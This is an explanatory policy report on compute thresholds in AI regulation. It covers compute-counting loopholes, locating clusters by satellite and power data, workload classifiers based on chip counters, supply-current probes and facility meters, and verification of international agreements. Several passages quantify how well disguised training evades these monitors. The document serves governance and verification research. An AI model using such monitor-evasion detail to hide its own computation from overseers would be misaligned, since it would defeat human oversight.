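A threshold on training compute relies on compute being a fair proxy for what a model can do. The researchers Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified four techniques that could each give a developer a more capable model than its reported compute suggests.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run and then 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning. The total is above the BIS rule's threshold of 10^26, but the rule applied to "any AI model training run", so the developer could have claimed that these were two runs, both too small to report. The FRONTIER Act's July text adds the two amounts together.

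*Reuse of larger models* includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a big one. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. If those tokens came from a frontier model, the small model could gain much of its ability, but the count would not include the frontier model's compute.

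In *model expansion*, a developer enlarges a trained model, for instance by adding layers, and continues training it. The larger model keeps what the smaller one learned, so it needs less compute than training from scratch would. A law that treats the larger model as new and counts only the compute used after the expansion will understate the total compute used to train it.

*Inference-time compute* is the computation a model does while answering. A developer can improve a model's results without increasing its training compute by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best attempt.

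Better drafting can deal with the first technique and probably the third, because a rule can add up all the compute that went into one line of models. It can't easily deal with the other two. A rule that counted the compute of every larger model whose outputs a developer had used would be very hard to apply, because the developer may not know how much compute those models used, and much of the internet now contains AI-written text. Compute used to generate answers falls outside any definition of training. A cluster threshold has an advantage here too, because an owner has to report the same chips whether the chips are used to train a model or run one.

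### A fixed number in a growing field

When BIS proposed its rule in September 2024, it said the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Grok 4 passed it the following year. If growth has continued at the same rate, the largest runs of 2026 are more than ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one. Belfield cites a forecast that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, two thousand times the American threshold, will be possible by 2030.

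Reporting thresholds get cheaper to reach over time. A 10^25 FLOP run takes 100 days on 2,900 H100s, which cost about $100 million at their release price. Each new generation of hardware lowers that cost, so the rules start to cover smaller companies whose models are far behind the frontier. That is a reason to raise the threshold, and a study that Ansari cites recommends that the EU move to 10^26 and review the figure periodically. But better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator can't respond to both trends by changing one number, so it has to decide whether to monitor the developers at the frontier or every model above a certain level of danger.

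Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they are only a first filter, which governments should review regularly. Belfield argues that officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it, whereas the developer can estimate compute in advance. A threshold identifies the few projects that deserve a closer look, and tests then determine how dangerous each model is.

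This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If the first consequence of crossing the threshold is a few hundred hours of paperwork, a false alarm does little damage. The defence works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss harmful models, because no one looks more closely at a model that falls below them. The rules therefore need to cover a wide range of models, and someone needs the authority to extend them.

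Lawmakers have been reluctant to grant that authority. Executive Order 14110 let Commerce redefine its thresholds as needed. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold but contains no formula for doing so. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make the regulator review the threshold at least every two years, but allow it only to raise the number. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. A 2025 bill was stricter. It would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the change would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This caution is understandable because a regulator that can lower a threshold at will can extend its own reach. But improving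 algorithms are more likely to require lowering a threshold than raising it, and these bills forbid or obstruct lowering it.

### Self-reported figures

All of these regimes rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom (where developers submit models for testing voluntarily) has an independent technical way to confirm that a compute figure is accurate or that a developer has declared every relevant run. Fines and audits only partly solve this problem. The FRONTIER Act's audits would cover only large frontier developers, and a company that reports that its largest run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not qualify as one.

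Sastry and colleagues suggested that both developers and cloud providers report training compute, which would make lying harder. A regulator could then calculate a run's compute twice, once from the developer's parameters and tokens and once from the provider's chips and hours. If the developer declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP but the provider's records show enough chip-hours for 2 × 10^26, the developer may have hidden a run, or it may have spent the rest on failed experiments and on serving customers. The regulator could not tell which from the records alone, so it would need technical evidence of what the chips were doing.

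## Finding and counting large clusters from outside

Regulators can compare a developer's figures with its cloud provider's only if someone has declared the cluster. To find an undeclared one, a government can track chips from the factory or look for the site that holds them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes satellite images, energy and customs data, financial records and whistleblowers as "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that need no consent from the country under suspicion. Most of these methods measure something other than chips, such as heat or power use, so an analyst has to convert the result into a number of chips, which adds error.

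### Chip sales, customs data and registries

The number of AI chips sold limits how much compute all the world's hidden clusters could contain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026, figures that *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used as a cross-check. These estimates are uncertain, and they don't show where the chips went.

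Analysts can compare estimates of total AI compute with the sites they have found. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database of AI data centres, compiled through a dedicated public search, covered about 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and often misses sites below 100 megawatts.

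Customs data record chips and servers that cross a border. If a region imports far more than its declared data centres need, the surplus suggests an undeclared cluster. The number and type of imported chips give the cluster's maximum speed. The records omit chips made inside the country, and smugglers mislabel cargo or send it through third countries. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, although a buyer can hide behind shell companies.

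A chip registry of the kind Marsh proposed could identify each chip by its serial number. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in which data-centre operators register their chips and update the entry when they sell any. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set one up in less than a year. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones, since fewer than 20 factories make them. But a registry contains only what owners enter, so a government would still need a way to check it.

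### Electricity and building permits

A grid operator knows the size of each site's connection and how much electricity the site uses. A domestic regulator can ask for these figures, while a foreign government may have to obtain them by espionage.

Confusing a data centre's power capacity with its electricity consumption causes large errors. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 403 very large US data centres and checked it against satellite images. They estimated that these sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year. The two estimates differ only because the lower one assumes that the sites ran at 48% of capacity on average, and the higher one assumes 70%.

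Some sites also generate their own power. The owner of Colossus 2 in Memphis installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so Tennessee's grid records alone would understate the site's power use.

Better US data may be coming. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt is enough for about 500 H100s with their cooling, so the survey would cover sites far smaller than the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. However, it is meant to measure energy use, and most data centres do little AI work. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate from 2024 that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power.

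Building permits can reveal a site before it opens. US operators normally also apply for an air-quality permit, because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. This permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to cover the site's peak load, so the total capacity can be used to estimate that load, but this is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites. Epoch AI therefore looks for several sources. Its six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Permits also describe plans, which change, and many governments don't publish them.

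### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show land clearing and new buildings, but analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

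Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. This is close to the 212 megawatts calculated from the flow rate in a permit document.

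Other comparisons were less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for a site's power, the cooling model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside, even though one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips.

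Infrared images can reveal heat from a building even when its equipment is out of sight, and can help show whether a site is running. Wasil and colleagues consider them especially promising for finding concealed data centres, but note that an owner could avoid detection by building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water. Nobody has published a detection rate for deliberately hidden sites.

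### From megawatts to chips

Once analysts have a figure for a site's power, they can estimate the number of chips:

chips = facility power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead × peak PUE)

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and network cards in its server. The IT overhead covers other computing equipment, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by that of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

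Suppose a site with an unknown owner has 100 megawatts of facility power. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, gives 210 megawatts for 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, or 1.9 kilowatts each. A GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, and an H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts of server power.

| Chips at the site | Facility power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
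|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7–2.0 kW | 49,000–57,000 | 49,000–57,000 |
| GB200 | 2.6–3.0 kW | 33,000–38,000 | 82,000–96,000 |

If the 100 megawatts is a satellite estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the full range is 35,000 to 134,000 H100-equivalents. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is between 3.5 × 10^19 and 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10^20 FLOP/s, falls within this range, so the estimate could justify an inspection but could not show that the owner had broken the reporting rule. Learning which chips the site uses would narrow the range from about fourfold to a little over twofold.

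### Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied these methods to a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out. The four finished buildings in the other zones have cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

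Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicates that they were turning. They judged that three buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December.

No image showed which chips were inside. They inferred the type from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated that the site held 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. Together, these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). As a check, they calculated that the site would have used 11% of the 910C chips sold, which they thought plausible.

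Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the leading cluster, which was then at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have had only 13%. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to about 1.5 million, which lowers the 7% to between 5% and 6%.

Much of the gap comes from the chips. If Horinger's four buildings are about equal in size, the three in use provide around 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt of electrical power for computing, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. An analyst who assumed Horinger used American chips would have overestimated its computing capacity about threefold.

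The study is good evidence that outsiders can roughly estimate the size of a large site in a country that has not invited them to inspect it. It is weaker evidence that they could discover a secret site, because Huawei had published documents about the campus and made no apparent effort to hide it. Totals for whole countries are even less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells such data, counted more than 1,000 facilities there with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts.

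### Insiders and inspectors

An employee or contractor can reveal details that images don't show, such as the type of chip, the number of racks or the customer's name. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The commission paid $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. A tip can be precise or entirely false, so it has no standard margin of error. A government hiding a cluster could also keep its staff few and isolated, and Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. Intelligence agencies can also use informants, intercepted messages and hacked records, but outsiders can't judge how often these would succeed.

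Inspectors can replace an estimate with a count. In Scher and Thiergart's low-technology scheme, each country declares its AI data centres and registers the chips in them, and inspectors then look for a random sample of those chips. If 1% of a site's registered chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is gone, whether the site should hold 30,000 chips or 300,000. This works only if the inspector chooses which chips to check. Sampling also can't reveal chips that the operator never registered, so inspectors would have to search the building too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends comparing data centres with their designs, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could rule out hidden rooms.

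The more notice an operator gets before a visit, the less the count proves. Suppose an operator has moved 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret site. They fit in 125 eight-chip servers, which it could bring back by truck within a few days and remove again after the inspectors left. This would be much harder with only a few hours' warning. An operator with two sites could show the same servers at both, unless inspectors visited the sites simultaneously or marked the servers they had counted. Notice matters less for judging how many chips a building could hold, because nobody can remove a substation or a row of cooling towers in a week. Operators have legitimate reasons to want some warning, such as protecting customers' data. Cameras that run between visits would reduce the need for surprise.

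In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) found no technological obstacle to periodic inspections or to tracking chip shipments. Scher and Thiergart, however, point to a political obstacle. Some data centres run governments' classified networks, so countries would resist opening every site above a certain size.

### Small sites and chips already sold

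A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts for its servers, or 9 to 10 with cooling and other overheads. That is about a quarter of the average capacity of the sites that Guidi and colleagues studied, and thousands of ordinary buildings use as much power. Scher and Thiergart think a search for data centres may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that a government could hide a site with 5,000. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory and searching for buildings only as a supplement. They were considering a state that would spend billions of dollars on cheating, but they say monitoring data centres may be enough to enforce a domestic law against companies.

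Stricter limits depend even more on tracking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, so no satellite could pick them out. The draft relies on supply-chain records, informants and "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, among other methods.

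A registry that began with newly made chips would miss the millions already in use. Governments could trace many of these through sales records and owners' inventories, especially because five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Resold or smuggled chips would be much harder to find, and so would Huawei chips if China did not take part.

These gaps would shrink as a share of the world's AI compute. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that this total would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if a new registry recorded every new chip, the share missing from it would fall by 90% in two years. But even a small share can be dangerous. A registry that located 95% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 would still miss about 45,000, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. That is enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under 100 days.

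## Detecting what a known cluster is doing

Satellite images and inspections can show roughly how many chips a building holds, but those chips could be training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Researchers call telling these jobs apart workload classification. A verifier would like to do it without reading the operator's code or data, which is possible if training leaves a physical trace that other work doesn't. The best candidate is a regular fluctuation in the cluster's power use.

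### The rhythm of a training run

Developers normally train large models synchronously, with all the chips taking each step together. The chips first calculate at close to full power, then exchange results so that every copy of the model receives the same correction. Much of their circuitry sits idle during the exchange while they wait for the network. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at once, often about once a second, throughout the run. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that a large cluster's power use may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second.

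Inference has no such shared cycle. Users' requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds them to the queue and removes them at every step. Power use still fluctuates, but over many frequencies.

Estimates of the length of a training step vary. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives one power swing every 1 to 20 seconds, while *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) gives a range of seconds to tens of seconds. At least one such cycle has shown up on a public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion contained a swing that repeated every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem, then traced it to the data centres' workload.

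The rhythm could also help with runs that a developer splits between sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that the sites working on one synchronous run follow the same timing. A verifier with a meter at each site could look for matching rhythms.

### What cloud providers already record

Cloud providers have the easiest access to evidence. They already record chip-hours for billing, and power use and network traffic for maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six providers, proposes that a provider list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model, and ask anyone renting one what they will use it for. The provider would then compare the answer with the output of an automatic classifier and investigate mismatches. A frontier training run in 2024 would have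 stood out because of its tens of thousands of chips, steady utilisation, pattern of traffic between machines and limited contact with the internet.

Ansari reports that such classifiers identify AI training with 95% accuracy. The figure comes from a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing system, but it measures how well a classifier could tell which of ten model architectures an AI job used, so it is weak evidence of how well classifiers separate training from inference. Researchers in such studies also ran most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody tried to deceive the classifier.

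Even 95% accuracy may not be good enough. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs. If it misclassifies 5% of each group, it will catch nine or ten of the undeclared runs but also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, and software can read these measurements without slowing the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to the B200. The runs included language models, image generators, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulations. They then trained a random forest on the recordings, which is a classifier that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

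The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2% of cases. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Its accuracy was at least 99.4% on types of GPU that were not in its training data, so a regulator might not need a separate classifier for every new chip.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. It caught 95.2% on average when the kinds of disguise were new to the classifier. Detection rates were lowest, at 43% to 87%, for disguises whose designers had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, with rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because frontier runs use many thousands of chips, but the largest machine in the study had only eight.

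Whoever owns a machine controls the software that reads its counters. A company that owns its chips could therefore send the verifier invented readings or replay old ones, unless monitoring built into the chip protected the readings. Better classifiers cannot fix this weakness. The method already suits cloud providers, because a customer who rents chips cannot alter what the provider sees.

### A probe on the supply cables

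A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring electricity outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier correctly sorted 97% of the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, including recordings of models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

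The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's current when it updated the model's parameters, which never happens during inference. The current dips because the speed of the memory limits this step, so the chip calculates less. The method doesn't need equipment as fast as Gargiulo and Kulp used. When they kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, and at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the dip.

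These results come from one chip, and the "inference" consisted only of reading prompts, not generating answers. A later test suggests that the classifiers may not transfer well to other software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two versions published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Probes would also be laborious to install and guard on tens of thousands of chips.

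### A meter at the facility input

One meter on a building's power feed could cover all the chips inside, and the verifier could own it and seal it against tampering. But the meter would record the main computing job's power use combined with that of everything else in the building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether the rhythm of training would still be visible. They had no recordings from a real facility, so all their detection results come from simulated data.

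Their model of the meter has four parts:

meter reading = constant overhead + main job + background jobs + noise

When the main job is training, its power alternates between a high phase, which fills 55% to 80% of each step, and a low phase, in which it falls by about 30%. Each simulated run has 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second (hertz, or Hz). Step length varies randomly by about 10%, and the average rate drifts because one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. When the main job is inference, the simulated load is steady, with irregular fluctuations and short bursts as the system reads new prompts. In both cases the main job accounts for 90% of peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest, so the detector has to pick out one strong rhythm among several weak ones.

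The drift defeats simple methods. A test that looked for a sharp peak at one frequency caught 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
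2. In every frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and divide each by the frame's median.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score, where

   score = average over the frames of [log(relative strength) − jump from the previous frame]

   and a jump of 1/16 Hz counts as 1.
4. Report training if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from simulated windows without a large training run.

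The penalty for jumps lets the path follow a slowly drifting rhythm but discourages it from jumping between random peaks. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the tracker detected every run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift simulated.

A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. A meter that recorded only total energy every few minutes would miss the rhythm.

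Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to hide from it. The most effective concealment hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. In small-scale experiments, the strongest forms of concealment required 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

### From a five-minute window to a whole run

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a cluster that never trained anything would set off about three false alarms a day (288 × 0.01 = 2.9). The chance of a day without any would be about 6%. A regulator watching 100 such clusters would receive nearly 300 false alarms a day. Shorter windows would produce even more. If the 3.06% rate for on-chip counters applied to every 30-second window, a single chip would cause 88 false alarms a day.

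A verifier therefore has to combine the evidence from many windows before accusing anyone. This is feasible because a frontier run lasts for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues gave each window a weight that depends on how unusual its score is:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is approximately the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that scored at least as high. A window in the top 1% has a weight of 5, and a typical one has about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the weights and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows that each outscored all 5,000 would be enough, so obvious training could trigger an alarm within ten minutes.

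If a cluster is not training, the weights average 1, and the product has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The alarm went off on three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. For the regulator with 100 clusters, the chance of any false accusation would be at most 10%.

Under the hardest concealment to detect, this test caught 87% of runs within a day. In 25 of those 200 runs, the evidence did not build up at all, so the test would probably never have flagged them. Under another strong form of concealment, it caught 95% of runs within three hours and all of them within six.

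The calculation also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. In a real building, equipment with a steady cycle could cause a false alarm in every window, and multiplying the weights would then make the verifier more confident in a wrong conclusion.

| Measuring point | Data | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's records | Over 3,000 jobs | 95%, for telling AI jobs apart | None tested | Covers only rented chips |
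| Counters on the chip | 1,404 runs on nine GPU types | 98.2% | 43–87% | The owner can forge readings |
| Probe on supply cables | 930 recordings of one H200 | 97% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Needs a probe at each chip |
| Meter at facility input | Simulations | At least 96%, with 1% false alarms | 27% of windows, 87% of runs in a day | No test at a real facility |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because each study used different workloads and disguises. The facility meter has the most practical design for an inspector but the weakest evidence.

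### The rhythm on a real power feed

The simulated training follows a published model built on measurements of real chips and data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. Better data are hard to get. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all research on such power swings uses artificial load profiles or ones derived from computer logs, partly because companies keep their facilities' measurements private.

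Other equipment and software can produce a similar rhythm. The power-management system of an Nvidia A100 oscillated at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz when its load varied, which is within the tracker's range. A company that processes large batches of prompts overnight may also create a regular cycle. A verifier could catalogue each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the equipment. Even then, an alarm would only justify asking the operator for an explanation.

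The tracker may also miss some ordinary training. It searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but other estimates put a training step at up to tens of seconds. The verifier could look for slower cycles by using longer frames.

Grid rules are harder to deal with. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the US utility Southern Company limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes every frequency the tracker uses. A 30% drop at a 1,000-megawatt cluster would be 300 megawatts, so large sites will have to smooth their demand to comply, for instance with batteries. This will weaken the signal at the grid connection even if the operator has nothing to hide. The verifier could place its meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, but that would require more access to the building and, if the batteries are inside the server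 racks, many more meters.

### How much computing took place

A rhythm can show that a cluster is training, but a law with a compute threshold also depends on the amount. Total electricity use looks like a natural measure, because every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much hidden work a verifier could rule out from this total. They split the energy as follows:

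total energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead

The verifier sees only the total energy used, and the same total can correspond to very different amounts of computation. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers. Even among 16-bit operations, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data.

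The researchers expressed the uncertainty as a fraction of the work the chip could do at its declared precision. They showed that hidden work equal to at least 0.41 of this capacity could go unnoticed, and calculated an upper limit of 1.16. The limit can exceed 1 because chips run faster at lower precision. A power meter could therefore miss as much hidden work as the chip could do at its declared precision.

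The limit would fall to about 0.34 if the verifier could re-run the declared work on its own hardware and also observe the chip's clock speed, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power. But no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. These results are for single chips, and nobody has extended the calculation to a cluster. For now, a power meter is much better suited to detecting a large training run than to proving that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

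### Looking for anything undeclared

The classifiers described so far learn what training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. The alternative is to learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson's November 2026 study tested this with 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200. The detector was trained only on recordings of the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

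The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously and had it raise an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

The false-alarm results are less conclusive. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. The detector raised none during those 29 minutes of inference, which is still statistically compatible with a rate of about six an hour, or 150 a day for each chip. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters. A commercial operator serving many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work. An alarm would also mean only that the work was undeclared.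 The detector was in alarm almost constantly while the chip ran scientific-style calculations that Kimpson had left out of the declaration.

The method's greatest weakness is its reference data. Kimpson used some recordings to teach the detector what declared work looks like and others to set the alarm threshold so that 95% of them fell below it. If about 5% of the threshold recordings contain training, the threshold rises until the detector treats training as normal. Ninety seconds of training among 28 minutes of recordings reduced detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

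An honest mistake had the same effect. When Kimpson used recordings of the idle chip to set the threshold but not to train the detector, the detector missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Leaving idle recordings out of both sets was less dangerous, because the detector then flagged nearly all idle time, which made the error obvious.

A verifier can test a detector that has raised no alarms by running some training openly. This exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of the known training. The detector with the contaminated threshold passed the same test, flagging more than 99% of the openly run training, but it still missed the hidden run, which looked more like inference. The test training therefore has to resemble the cheating the verifier is worried about.

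Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days, because a detector built from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. But an inspector cannot see what a chip is running, so to be sure that the operator is not training during the recording, the inspector needs separate evidence, such as logs that the verifier can check by re-running part of the work.

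## Proving to another government how chips were used

If a company lies about its training runs, its government can search its offices and question its staff under oath. Two rival states that agree to limit AI training have no such authority over each other, and neither wants to hold back alone. When asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes this answer to show that people disagree about whether one country can safely hold back by itself.

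Each state wants evidence about the other's data centres that it can check for itself. But those data centres hold trade secrets and customers' data, and may also hold military work and model weights that an inspector could copy. So the verifier has to confirm a claim about a computation without seeing its contents.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, divides the verifier's job into four tasks:

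1. Confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computation.
2. Test whether those models, data and code obey the agreed rules.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

Most of the technical proposals deal with the first and third tasks. The second depends on how well people can test whether a model is dangerous, and Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof of a training run's size would not show that limiting size makes the world safer. Satellites, informants and chip registries help with the last task.

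### Shavit's scheme

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out the most influential design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a language model.) It covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer devices alone. The scheme works as follows:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and saves a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, and changing a single weight changes the hash.
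2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
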